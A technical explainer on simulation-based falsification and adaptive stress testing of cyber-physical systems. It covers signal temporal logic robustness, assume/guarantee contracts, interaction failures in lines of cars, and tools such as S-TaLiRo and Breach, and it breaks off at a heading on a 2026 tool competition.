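# Simulation-Based Falsification and Adaptive Stress Testing for Finding Interaction Failures

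## What the searches look for and why component proofs leave room for them

Simulation-based falsification tests software-controlled machines, such as cars, aircraft and robots. Engineers write down precisely what the machine must do in every run, build a simulator of the machine and its surroundings, and let a search program choose the conditions for each run until a run violates the requirement. S-TaLiRo and Breach are two of the best-known falsification tools. Adaptive stress testing is a closely related method that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward, to look for the most likely failure. The main alternative to both is mathematical proof, and the comparison depends largely on one class of failure, in which parts that each work as specified go wrong together.

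### The loop inside the simulator

A line of cars on a single-lane road shows how such a test works. Each car has adaptive cruise control, which measures the distance and speed of the car ahead and brakes or accelerates to keep a set gap. Suppose engineers want to test one car's controller, which is the system under test. The rest of the simulator is the environment model, which represents the other cars, the road, the wind and the radar's errors. At each time step, the controller receives a measurement and issues a command, the environment model computes what happens next, and the controller measures the result. The controller and the environment model form a closed loop, so a small error early in a run can affect everything after it.

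The search chooses certain quantities in the environment model, called disturbances, such as how hard the lead car brakes in each second. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write x for the whole sequence of disturbances in a run and s for the resulting sequence of states. With the controller and the environment model fixed, the simulator is a function, s = f(x). The requirement, ψ, is a precise statement that every run must satisfy.

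For the cars, a natural requirement is a minimum headway, meaning the gap measured in seconds of driving. Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2021), in *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming*, write it as

p_leader(k) − p_follower(k) − h · v_follower(k) ≥ 0 at every time step k,

where p is position, v is speed and h is the headway, two seconds in their case study. The formula mentions both cars, so nobody can settle it by inspecting the follower's controller alone. Corso and colleagues make the same point about safety requirements in general: testers have to examine the system and its environment together. They also have to examine sequences, because a failure usually takes several disturbances in the right order, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run.

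### Three tasks

The survey separates three tasks that use this same loop. Falsification looks for any run that violates the requirement:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

Such a run is a counterexample. Falsification tools usually guide their search with robustness, a measure of how far a run is from violating the requirement. They don't require estimates of how probable the disturbances are.

Adaptive stress testing does need one. It takes a disturbance model, a probability distribution p(x) that engineers draw up from expert knowledge or from data, and looks for the most likely failure:

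maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use an example to explain why likelihood matters. An oncoming car can always swerve into our lane too late for any controller to avoid a collision. An unconstrained search may well return that run, which is a true counterexample but gives the engineer almost no useful information. Ranking failures by probability moves it down the list, though the ranking is only as accurate as the probability distribution used to compute it.

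The remaining task is to estimate how often the system fails:

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}],

where x follows the disturbance model and the bracket equals 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise. Regulators care about this number, and it calls for sampling methods of its own. The most likely failure does not supply it. A system may have one fairly probable way to fail, or a million improbable ways that add up to more.

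### What a proof gives, and what a search can run on

Formal verification proves that a property holds in every run allowed by a mathematical model of the system. A search can show that the property fails in the simulator by finding a counterexample, but finding none does not prove that the property holds, because a counterexample may lie in an untried run. A summary of the field from the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how confident anyone can be that a system is safe after a search finds no failure.

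Lee and colleagues write that exhaustive methods have trouble with large and complicated state spaces, so people who use them tend to simplify the model or verify only part of the system. An automated theorem prover can also stop without a proof, leaving the question unresolved. A simulator only has to be able to produce the next state, so it can include elaborate models of the surroundings and run the actual software. Lee and colleagues did this with prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system then under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration, and their search needed no knowledge of the system's internals. Proofs are also difficult for large neural networks. In 2020, Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for proofs that analyze the weights.

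### Contracts

The standard way to verify a large system is to prove properties of its parts and combine the results. Engineers do this with contracts, which state what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. In the definition Sharf and colleagues use, a component satisfies its contract if every output it can produce meets the guarantee whenever the input meets the assumption. The contract does not restrict the output for any other input.

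A compositional proof derives the requirement on the whole system from the contracts alone. For two components in series, the 2021 paper reduces this to three checks:

- Whatever the whole system may assume of its surroundings must imply what the first component assumes.
- Together with the first component's guarantee, it must also imply what the second component assumes.
- With both guarantees in place, the requirement on the whole must follow.

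When all the contracts are linear inequalities, standard software can do each check by solving a set of small optimisation problems. Sharf and colleagues apply this to a following car, which they split into a perception unit and a driving unit. The perception unit reports the leader's position and speed with bounded noise and up to 0.1 seconds of delay, and the driving unit acts on those reports. All three checks pass. Either unit can then be replaced without new work on the other, as long as the replacement meets the same contract.

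A line of cars is harder, because each controller acts on its car and the car's motion feeds back to the controller. It is circular to argue that the controller is safe if the car behaves as assumed, and that the car behaves as assumed if the controller is safe. Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2022), in *Contract Composition for Dynamical Control Systems*, avoid this circularity by letting a component's assumptions at step k depend only on outputs up to step k − 1, so the proof can advance one step at a time. They checked a line of 100 cars, 198 components in all, in under five minutes on a laptop. This proof scaled well once every component had a simple contract, so the common claim that proofs do not scale is too broad. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses Pacti, an open-source Python package for such calculations, which computes a system's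 contract from those of its components.

### Five cars

In a constructed example with simple numbers, five cars drive in a line. A car's speed swing is the difference between its highest and lowest speed as it slows down and speeds up again. Each follower's swing is 1.2 times that of the car ahead. A follower keeps a safe gap if the swing ahead is at most 15 km/h and loses it if the swing is larger. Its contract therefore assumes a swing ahead of at most 15 km/h, and guarantees a safe gap and a swing of its own at most 1.2 times as large. The lead car has a speed swing of 10 km/h.

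| Car | Swing of the car ahead (km/h) | Assumption holds? | Own swing (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | yes | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 14.4 |
| 4 | 14.4 | yes | 17.28 |
| 5 | 17.28 | no | no guarantee |

Car 5 loses its safe gap even though every car has met its contract, including car 5, whose contract doesn't cover swings above 15 km/h. A line of four cars would have been safe. A line of n cars is safe only if the first swing times 1.2^(n−2) is at most 15 km/h, so with five cars the first swing can be at most about 8.7 km/h.

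Real cars also amplify disturbances. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles of driving and found that all seven amplify disturbances from car to car. In one experiment, seven identical cars followed a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. The 6 mph dip grew by a factor of about 1.23 per car and reached 25 mph at the last car. That car fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control operates, and control went back to the driver, although nothing had broken in any of the cars.

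### Contracts that do not fit, and assumptions that are not true

People often cite cases like the five cars as evidence that compositional proof misses interactions. That runs together two different situations.

In the five-car line as described, the engineers verified each car against its contract and stopped there. Nobody asked whether the guarantee of car 4 implies the assumption of car 5. A full compositional proof has to ask, and it would have failed at exactly that point, since 17.28 is more than 15. What let the failure through was the missing composition step. (The failed check would not by itself show that a real line of cars loses its gap, because a contract only sets an upper limit and actual cars may amplify less. A simulated run can show which it is.)

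Suppose instead that the engineers do the whole proof, assuming that the lead car's speed never swings by more than 8 km/h. The swings ahead of the followers are then at most 8, 9.6, 11.5 and 13.8 km/h, every follower's assumption holds, and the proof is correct. On the road, a lead car swings by 12 km/h. The swing ahead of car 4 is then 17.28 km/h, and car 4 loses its gap. Checking the contracts against each other would not have caught this, because they do fit together. The false assumption is the 8 km/h limit on the lead car.

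In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) express this dependence as a formula: if the model satisfies the guarantee, and the assumptions linking the model to the real system are true, then the real system satisfies the guarantee too. Without the second condition, the guarantee applies only to the model. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Of the labels they assigned to these assumptions, 53.8% concern the model and only 8.5% concern sensing and perception, which a cruise control depends on at every step. They interpret this as a sign that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it.

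The hundred-car proof also has a premise of this sort. Its contracts don't limit how quickly the lead car can slow down. If that car stops instantly while a follower is driving at 100 km/h exactly two seconds behind, the follower has to lose half its speed within one second to keep the headway. This requires a deceleration of about 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. The simulated follower in the paper can keep the headway because it has no braking limit. The example demonstrates modularity and scale, as Sharf and colleagues intended, but it is not a result about real traffic.

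Searches can also rest on false premises. If the environment model caps the lead car's swing at 8 km/h, no search will test a swing of 12. Gunter and colleagues also simulated their line of cars, using a model fitted to measured driving and the lead car's actual braking as input. The last simulated car slowed only to about 33 mph, so cruise control would have stayed on. The advantages of searching are more modest. A simulator can often represent more of the world than a provable model can, and it runs the parts together whether or not anybody wrote down what each requires of the others. How often this finds failures that real proofs miss is an empirical question.

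### Failure without a failed part

An interaction failure occurs when a system fails even though each component or agent meets its own specification. The idea comes from systems safety, especially the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) argues that safety and reliability are different properties, contrary to the common belief that reliable parts make a safe system, and distinguishes component failure accidents from component interaction accidents. Her leading example is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The most probable cause is that its landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal for them. The software took the signal for touchdown, as its engineers had learned to expect, and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*,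 investigators found compelling evidence for this sequence but had no flight data to confirm it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and depend tightly on one another. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that Perrow concentrated on combinations of failures, but that parts that have not failed can also interact unsafely. They also reject his claim that such accidents are inevitable, since designers can make the parts less dependent on one another or remove the hazard.

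The lander's software would have passed a test against its own specification. To find the problem, someone had to examine the legs and the software together, either on paper, with the false signal written into the legs' contract, or in a simulator that reproduced the signal. This is true whether or not we say the software failed. Leveson defines failure relative to a component's requirements, so on her terms it did not. A critic may find that definition too convenient and count the bad requirement as a software defect.

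To search for interaction failures in a simulator, engineers start with a requirement and choose the disturbances to apply, which together determine what the search can find. They then search for any counterexample or for the most likely one, in a single function or vehicle or in several at once. They need to check and sort the failures they find, because some will be artefacts of the simulator. If they find none, they need to justify how much evidence that provides. Only then are the results solid enough to compare or combine with a compositional proof.

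## Stating the requirement and choosing what the search may vary

A program cannot check a requirement such as "keep a safe gap" until someone makes it exact. Falsification tools usually take requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for describing how quantities such as speed or distance may change over time. STL has explicit time bounds, so "soon" must become something like "within 10 seconds". Tools can calculate a run's robustness directly from an STL formula.

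### Formulas and their scores

The simplest STL formula is an inequality, h ≥ 0, where h is any quantity calculated from the run at one moment. For a speed limit of 120, h is 120 − speed. Every other formula is built from such inequalities with three operators: "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "until" (U), which carries a time interval [a,b]. Engineers mostly write in abbreviations. F[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some time in the interval and is short for true U[a,b] φ. G[a,b] φ means that φ holds throughout the interval and is short for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ.

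Robustness follows the same structure. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t, the usual definition is:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h(t) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ("and") | min(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t)) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ ("or") | max(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t)) |
| φ₁ → φ₂ ("implies") | max(−ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t)) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
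| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the largest, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of min(ρ(φ₂, t′), the smallest ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t to t′) |

The score of a whole run is its robustness at time 0. A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, a negative score means the run violates it, and a score of zero is inconclusive. Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem in which the search tries inputs that lower the score and stops when the score drops below zero.

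### A speed limit as a search over ten numbers

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts from rest, and the search controls its throttle (0 to 100) and brake (0 to 325). The requirement AT1 sets a speed limit for the first 20 seconds:

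G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120).

At each moment the inequality has robustness 120 − speed, and G takes the smallest value in the window. The score is therefore 120 minus the top speed in the first 20 seconds.

A throttle signal can have infinitely many shapes, so the search chooses its value only at a few moments, called control points, and the tool fills in the rest. In this case there are seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, evenly spaced over a 50-second run and joined by smooth curves. A candidate input is a list of ten numbers. Two of them show how the score behaves:

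| Throttle values | Brake values | Top speed in the first 20 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | +0.42 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 120.2 | −0.21 |

The second input is a counterexample. With the first input, the throttle starts to close after the third control point, at 16.7 seconds, and the car passes 120 just after the window ends, which AT1 permits. The last two throttle values, at 41.7 and 50 seconds, come too late to affect the score, but the search still has to choose them.

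### A gap between two cars

AT1 concerns one car, but the formula for an interaction has to involve more than one, as the headway requirement did. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks of a yearly competition between falsification tools. One benchmark is a line of five "chasing cars" with positions y₁ to y₅. The search controls the throttle and brake of the first car, and the other four follow a fixed rule.

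Suppose the requirement in words is that neighbouring cars must stay more than 7.5 apart for the first 50 seconds. The gap between two neighbours is a difference of positions, "stay" becomes G[0,50], and "and" joins the four pairs:

G[0,50] (y₂ − y₁ > 7.5) ∧ G[0,50] (y₃ − y₂ > 7.5) ∧ G[0,50] (y₄ − y₃ > 7.5) ∧ G[0,50] (y₅ − y₄ > 7.5).

If the smallest gaps in a run are 12, 10, 9 and 8.1, the margins are 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.6, and the run scores 0.6. The search can disturb only the first car, so it affects the gap between cars 4 and 5 indirectly, as the disturbance passes along the line.

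Another requirement from the same benchmark nests two time operators:

G[0,70] F[0,30] (y₅ − y₄ ≥ 15).

At every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap must reach 15 at some point in the next 30 seconds. To violate this, the search must find a run in which the gap stays below 15 for 30 seconds without a break, so one brief close approach is not enough. The time bounds add up to 100 seconds, which is how long the simulation runs. A shorter run could end before it is clear whether the formula holds.

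### How the score misleads

A score can have the right sign and still be a poor guide. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, study what the field calls the scale problem. Their example requires the speed to be above 20 whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 rpm:

G[0,30] ((rpm > 4000) → (speed > 20)).

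At each moment the robustness is max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20). At 2,500 rpm and a speed of 30, that is max(1500, 10) = 1500. Slowing the car to 21 brings it closer to breaking the speed condition, but the score stays at 1500. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour instead would raise the score to 90,000. When conditions are joined by "and", the robustness is the smaller value. A car that is 40 km/h below a limit of 120 and 300 rpm below a limit of 4,750 scores 40, so the search tries to reduce the speed margin, although the engine is at 94% of its limit and the speed is at only 67%.

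This affects a lot of practical work, since most industrial requirements, according to the same paper, say that some trigger must lead to some response. Rescaling the signals to a common range is hard to do well because the best scale depends on which half of the requirement is easier to break, and engineers rarely know that beforehand. Zhang and colleagues attack one half at a time. A bandit algorithm picks the half, dividing its trials according to how well each option has worked so far. The reward is the fraction by which the search has reduced that half's robustness, so the units cancel. In the example, the tool would score the speed only at moments when the engine is above 4,000 rpm, because both halves have to fail at once. If the engine rarely exceeds 4,000 rpm, the tool has very few moments to score.

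QB-robustness, which the tool ForeSee uses, extends this to more deeply nested formulas. As Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues summarise it, the tool computes numbers only along one chosen path through the formula and treats everything else as true or false. If the path leads to the speed condition, moments with the engine at or below 4,000 rpm score +∞ and drop out of the minimum, and the other moments score speed − 20. The sign of the score is still correct, and the calculation never compares rpm with speed. But a run that never exceeds 4,000 rpm scores +∞, which gives the search no direction. ForeSee therefore also has to look for a path that lets the search make progress.

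Taking minimums and maximums also loses information. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that first breaks a speed limit of 10 at 20 seconds. The excess reaches 5 at 30 seconds, and the running score then stays at −5, even though the vehicle is back under the limit at 35 seconds and breaks it again between 40 and 45. The paper proposes a causation distance, which measures how far the current signal is from contributing to a violation. In this example the distance is 10 minus the current speed, so it rises as the vehicle slows down and falls as it speeds up again. This is useful to a search that chooses its inputs step by step, and CRLFal, a reinforcement learning tool in the 2026 competition, uses the distance as its reward at each step.

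An easier remedy leaves the score unchanged and reports the time that determined it. For AT1, this critical time is 20 seconds with both inputs. Finding the critical time takes more care when formulas are nested. For G[0,10] F[1,3] (x ≥ 0), Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show a signal for which the outer minimum occurs at 2 seconds but the value that determines the score occurs at 3. Lowering the signal slightly at 3 seconds reduces the score from 0.6 to 0.54. Their tool passes the critical time and the signal values at that time to a language model, which proposes the next input.

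Ordinary robustness can ignore timing. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, consider an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. If the airbag signal jumps from −1 to 1, operating after 1 millisecond and after 9.99 milliseconds both score 1. They add operators that average over the interval, which score the two cases at about 0.9 and 0.001, so a search can progressively delay the airbag until it misses the deadline.

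Even the way an engineer writes a formula matters. Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, use a rule that limits the speed to 50 in third gear or lower and to 200 otherwise. An engineer can write it in two logically equivalent ways:

- (low gear ∧ speed < 50) ∨ (¬low gear ∧ speed < 200)
- (low gear → speed < 50) ∧ (¬low gear → speed < 200)

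In second gear at a speed of 40, the first version scores 1, which is the margin on the gear, and the second scores 10, which is the margin on the speed. The paper also tests a version of robustness that adds the margins instead of keeping only the smallest. Which version is better depends on both the model and the requirement.

The hardest case is a score that does not change as the inputs vary. Four of the transmission requirements concern the gear, and one of them requires the transmission to stay in first for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Gears are whole numbers, so the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5, and small changes to the throttle usually don't affect it. ATheNA, another competition tool, lets engineers combine robustness with a scoring function of their own. Khandait and colleagues report that for the first-gear requirement, ATheNA's team gave robustness no weight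 and steered the first three throttle values towards 35%, 0% and 50%, with heavy braking. The team had found these inputs by reverse-engineering the model. This approach is sensible when engineers already suspect a failure, but it gives little help in finding an interaction that nobody has thought of.

### Control points, interpolation and ranges

The other half of the set-up is the list of disturbances. Its size grows quickly, as a count of runs on a coarse grid shows, with five values for each number:

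| Benchmark | What the search chooses | Numbers | Runs on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ground collision avoidance | starting roll, pitch and yaw | 3 | 125 |
| Automatic transmission | 7 throttle and 3 brake values | 10 | about 9.8 million |
| Chasing cars, fixed input format | 20 throttle and 20 brake values | 40 | about 9 × 10²⁷ |

At one second per run, the transmission grid would take 113 days. Falsification tools don't run full grids, but the growth in combinations affects them too. Breach, for example, can begin with "corner" inputs that combine extreme values. Trying every combination of extremes takes 1,024 runs for ten numbers and about 1.1 trillion for forty.

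Ernst, Hasuo and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification*, slow the growth in combinations by settling the input one time segment at a time. With five options in each of ten segments, the search then covers 50 options instead of 9.8 million combinations, but it can miss a failure whose early stages look unpromising. Starting with few control points also reduces the search. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) reports that simple, coarse inputs either solve typical falsification problems immediately or need only small modifications. This is a good reason to start with coarse inputs and refine them, though "typical" here means the problems that researchers have been using as tests.

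Coarse inputs also remove failures from the search. In the fixed format for chasing cars, each value lasts five seconds, so the search can never test how the line of cars responds when the first car taps its brakes for one second.

Interpolation has a similar effect. If the AT1 input that narrowly missed holds each throttle value constant for a seventh of the run, instead of joining the values with a curve, the first three values keep the throttle fully open for 21.4 seconds. The car therefore behaves exactly as it does under full throttle for the whole 20-second window and reaches 120.2, so the same ten numbers are now a counterexample.

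The range allowed for each variable excludes failures more visibly. The aircraft benchmark allows a starting roll of 36 to 51 degrees and a pitch of −72 to −63 degrees, so the search cannot find a crash that needs a starting roll of 60 degrees. A narrow range can still be right. In one benchmark, a controller moves a levitating magnet to a chosen position, normally between 1 and 3. When the requirement is that the magnet settle near 2, the chosen position is limited to between 1.95 and 2.05, because a command to move to 3 would trivially violate the requirement. The competition requires participants to justify such choices from the problem itself, without using knowledge of the solutions.

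### Starting states and other vehicles

Adding a vehicle enlarges the search only if the search controls that vehicle. The chasing-cars example needs 40 numbers because the search controls only one car and the other four follow a rule. A line of fifty cars under the same rule would still need only 40. If the search also controlled a second car, it would need 80 numbers, and the grid would grow to about 8 × 10⁵⁵ runs.

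Engineers also decide whether the other vehicles follow a script or react. A scripted car performs a sequence of actions fixed before the run. If the system under test brakes early, the scripted car continues its sequence and may miss the conflict or hit a car that any driver would have avoided. A reacting car chooses each action from the current situation, either by a fixed rule, as in the chasing cars, or by a policy that the search trains. A trained policy can be much better at provoking failures, but many of those failures may be unavoidable, like the one caused by the oncoming car's late swerve.

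### Ruling out invalid failures

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, trained such an adversary to make an automated car crash on a simulated two-lane highway. At each of up to 40 steps, the adversary can change lanes in either direction, speed up, slow down or do nothing. To separate real faults from crashes that the adversary forces, they use STL a second time, to sort the collisions. A collision is invalid if, at any time before it, the adversary

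- cut in without leaving a safe distance,
- braked in front of the automated car from less than a safe distance, or
- accelerated behind the automated car in the same lane.

All other collisions count as valid failures. With their constants, which are braking at 5 m/s² for both cars, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a 5-metre margin, the safe distance in metres for two cars in one lane is

(v_follower² − v_leader²)/10 + 0.2 · v_follower + 5,

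where both speeds are in metres per second. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, this comes to 10 metres. If the adversary cuts in at 20 m/s, it is 32.5 metres.

These labels depend heavily on the reaction time. Ten metres at 25 m/s is only 0.4 seconds of driving, compared with the two-second headway in the cruise control example. With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance would be 30 metres, so a crash after a cut-in 20 metres ahead, which the published rule counts as a valid failure, would become invalid. The rule about accelerating from behind is broad. Read literally, it discards a crash even if the acceleration happened much earlier and did not contribute to the crash. It also discards a run in which the automated car brakes for no reason in front of a car that is gathering speed, which could well be an interaction failure.

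The same study shows that a search can miss failures when it uses a narrow set of starting states. During training, both cars began at 25 m/s, pointing straight ahead. A second stage replayed the adversary's recorded actions while a genetic algorithm varied 11 numbers: the position, lane, target lane, heading and speed of each car, and the choice of recording. Starting speeds in this stage ranged from 20 to 29 m/s. With the same total budget, the two stages together found 60–70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone.

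Engineers can also write a validity condition into the requirement. One of the transmission requirements does this:

(G[0,30] rpm < 3000) → (G[0,4] speed < 35).

It has the same form as a contract. A run that reaches 4,500 rpm violates the assumption, so it satisfies the requirement with a score of at least 1,500, and the scale problem returns. If the condition concerns an input, limiting the input ranges avoids this problem. But engine speed is an output of the simulator, so the search cannot set it directly, and the condition has to go into the formula or into a filter on the results.

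### Checks before the first search

A few runs by hand can expose most of these mistakes. The first should be a known failure, which should score below zero, as full throttle does for AT1. If nobody knows of a failure, an engineer can create one by disabling the brakes in a copy of the model. This run catches errors in signs and units. For example, if the minimum gap is 7.5 metres but the simulator records distances in feet, a gap of 7 metres enters the formula as about 23 and scores +15.5 instead of −0.5. A search could then run for weeks without reporting a real violation.

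The next run to check is a near miss, which should score close to zero and clearly lower than a run with a comfortable margin. A score of 1,500 for a near miss suggests a scale problem. If several quite different inputs all score 0.5, the scores won't guide the search. For a requirement with a trigger and a response, at least one of these runs must set off the trigger and last long enough to cover the formula's time bounds.

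It also helps to check that the chosen control points and ranges can reproduce the known failure. Each range then needs a written reason, such as a physical limit, a measurement or a traffic rule. A limit taken from a contract, like the 8 km/h cap in the five-car example, needs independent support.

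## Searching with S-TaLiRo, Breach and their successors

With a requirement and a list of disturbances in hand, a falsification tool can start its search. Most tools run the same loop, which Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, in *S-TaLiRo*, set out for their toolbox in 2011:

1. The search method proposes an input, such as the ten throttle and brake values for AT1.
2. The tool turns these numbers into signals and runs the simulator.
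3. The tool calculates the run's robustness score.
4. If the score is negative, the tool stops and reports a counterexample. Otherwise the search method uses the score to choose the next input.
5. When the budget of simulations or time runs out, the tool returns the run with the lowest score.

Even when the search finds no counterexample, the lowest-scoring run shows engineers where the system came closest to failing. In the paper's demonstration, ten rooms share four heaters, which gives 3,360 combinations of heater positions and on/off states. The search varied ten starting temperatures and four values of an input signal, and it found a run scoring −0.429, in which at least one room became too cold.

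### Two toolboxes and the tools built on them

Breach appeared in 2010 as a toolbox for verifying systems and choosing their parameters. It could calculate robustness, but according to Annapureddy and colleagues it could not yet falsify arbitrary models in Simulink, the block-diagram language in which many car and aircraft engineers design control software. S-TaLiRo could do this, and it let users add their own search methods. Breach later gained falsification, and by 2020 Corso and colleagues described both tools as benchmark standards.

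Several current tools reuse parts of these two:

| Tool | What it builds on | How it chooses inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Python version of S-TaLiRo | any method the user plugs in |
| ARIsTEO | S-TaLiRo | S-TaLiRo's search, run on a surrogate model |
| ATheNA | S-TaLiRo's robustness calculation | simulated annealing on robustness and an engineer's own score |
| ForeSee | Breach | tree search over the formula, combined with CMA-ES |
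| FlexiFal | Breach's robustness calculation | a decision tree learned from earlier runs |
| LLM-Falsifier | Ψ-TaLiRo | a language model |

*PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the Python version of S-TaLiRo, which can also test real software and hardware connected to a simulator. A second mode keeps searching after the first negative score. This helps when the first counterexample breaks a speed limit by only 0.2 km/h and engineers want to know how bad the violation can get.

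### How each method picks the next input

Uniform random sampling draws every number independently from its range and ignores the scores. Every other method tries to learn something from earlier runs.

Simulated annealing makes a small change to the current input and simulates the result. It always accepts a lower score, and it accepts a score that is higher by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on. If the score rises by 2, the chance of acceptance is 61% at T = 4 and 2% at T = 0.5. Accepting higher scores early in the search lets it escape from a local minimum, meaning an input that scores lower than its neighbours without violating the requirement. The method takes little compute and suits fast simulators, but it can still get stuck. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), which uses annealing in Ψ-TaLiRo,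 treats 300 iterations without progress as a sign of a local minimum, which is a sensible point to restart elsewhere. S-TaLiRo has a method with adaptive restarts, and Ernst et al. (2020), in *ARCH-COMP 2020*, report that the tool used it on almost every benchmark that year.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) tests inputs in batches. It draws each batch from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves the centre towards the inputs with the lowest scores and stretches the distribution in the directions that brought improvement. When each input consists of ten numbers, the usual batch is ten inputs, so 300 simulations allow about 30 rounds. CMA-ES works well when an input has dozens of numbers, and when some of them have to change together. In *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, random sampling needed about twice as many simulations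 as Breach's CMA-ES. But *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) includes a requirement on which both Breach and the paper's own method did worse than random testing.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the runs so far and uses it to predict a score, with an uncertainty, for any untried input. A common rule is to test the input with the lowest value of prediction minus twice the uncertainty. An input predicted to score 5 ± 1 gets 3, and one predicted to score 8 ± 4 gets 0, so the search tries the second, more uncertain input. The method needs few simulations, but the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so it takes a thousand times longer for 1,500 runs than for 150. Bayesian optimisation works best when the simulator is slow and fewer than about 20 numbers describe the input.

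Some tools replace most of the simulations with a surrogate model. ARIsTEO runs the original simulator once, fits a simple equation that predicts the next outputs from recent inputs and outputs, and uses that equation to search for a failure. It then checks the candidate failure on the original simulator. If the failure does not occur, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the equation and searches again. It is intended for simulators that take hours per run. FlexiFal uses a decision tree to predict the score directly from the inputs. Each branch ends in a set of ranges, for example "second throttle value above 80 and first brake value below 20", and the tool samples from the ranges with the lowest predicted scores. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also presents a version with a neural network. FReaK, which took part in the competition in 2025 but not in 2026, approximates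 the system with a linear model, for which it can calculate the least robust run.

FalCAuN learns an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that gives an output for each input. To do this, it must round off the signals. For the transmission, it allows three throttle levels and two brake levels, which can change every two seconds. A model checker, a program that searches all of an automaton's behaviours, then looks for a violation, and FalCAuN tries any it finds on the simulator. The tool can reuse the automaton for other requirements on the same system. It can't handle very short time bounds, such as 0.05 seconds, because it would need a control point at least that often.

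ForeSee, which calculates numbers along only one path through the formula at a time, chooses that path with the standard UCB1 rule. The rule favours the highest value of

average reward + c · √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the total number of trials, n is the number on that path, and c is 0.2 in the competition. A path with few trials gets a larger bonus. After choosing a path, ForeSee runs up to ten rounds of CMA-ES on it and updates the average.

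Other tools build a tree of partial runs and extend the promising ones. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) treats this search as a motion-planning problem and reports better results than alternative approaches on a simulated car that avoids obstacles. The simulator must be able to resume from a partial run, which many simulators connected to real software cannot do.

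Reinforcement learning chooses the input during the run. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent observes the output at each time step, chooses the next input value and receives a reward calculated from the formula. CRLFal, new to the competition in 2026, trains one neural network to choose inputs and another to estimate future reward. A chasing-cars run has 20 five-second segments, so an agent that makes one choice per segment can learn from 2,000 choices in 100 runs, instead of from one score per run. This suits requirements whose violation takes a long sequence of well-timed actions. Training the networks takes extra computing time, which simulation counts don't include.

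Language models use the meaning of the requirement as well as the scores. LLM-Falsifier sends its model the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and up to ten recent runs with their scores and critical times, then requests one new input at a time. GLLMPro, another 2026 entrant, requests up to eight inputs at once from OpenAI's GPT-5 and discards any that are invalid or already tried.

### The 2026 competition

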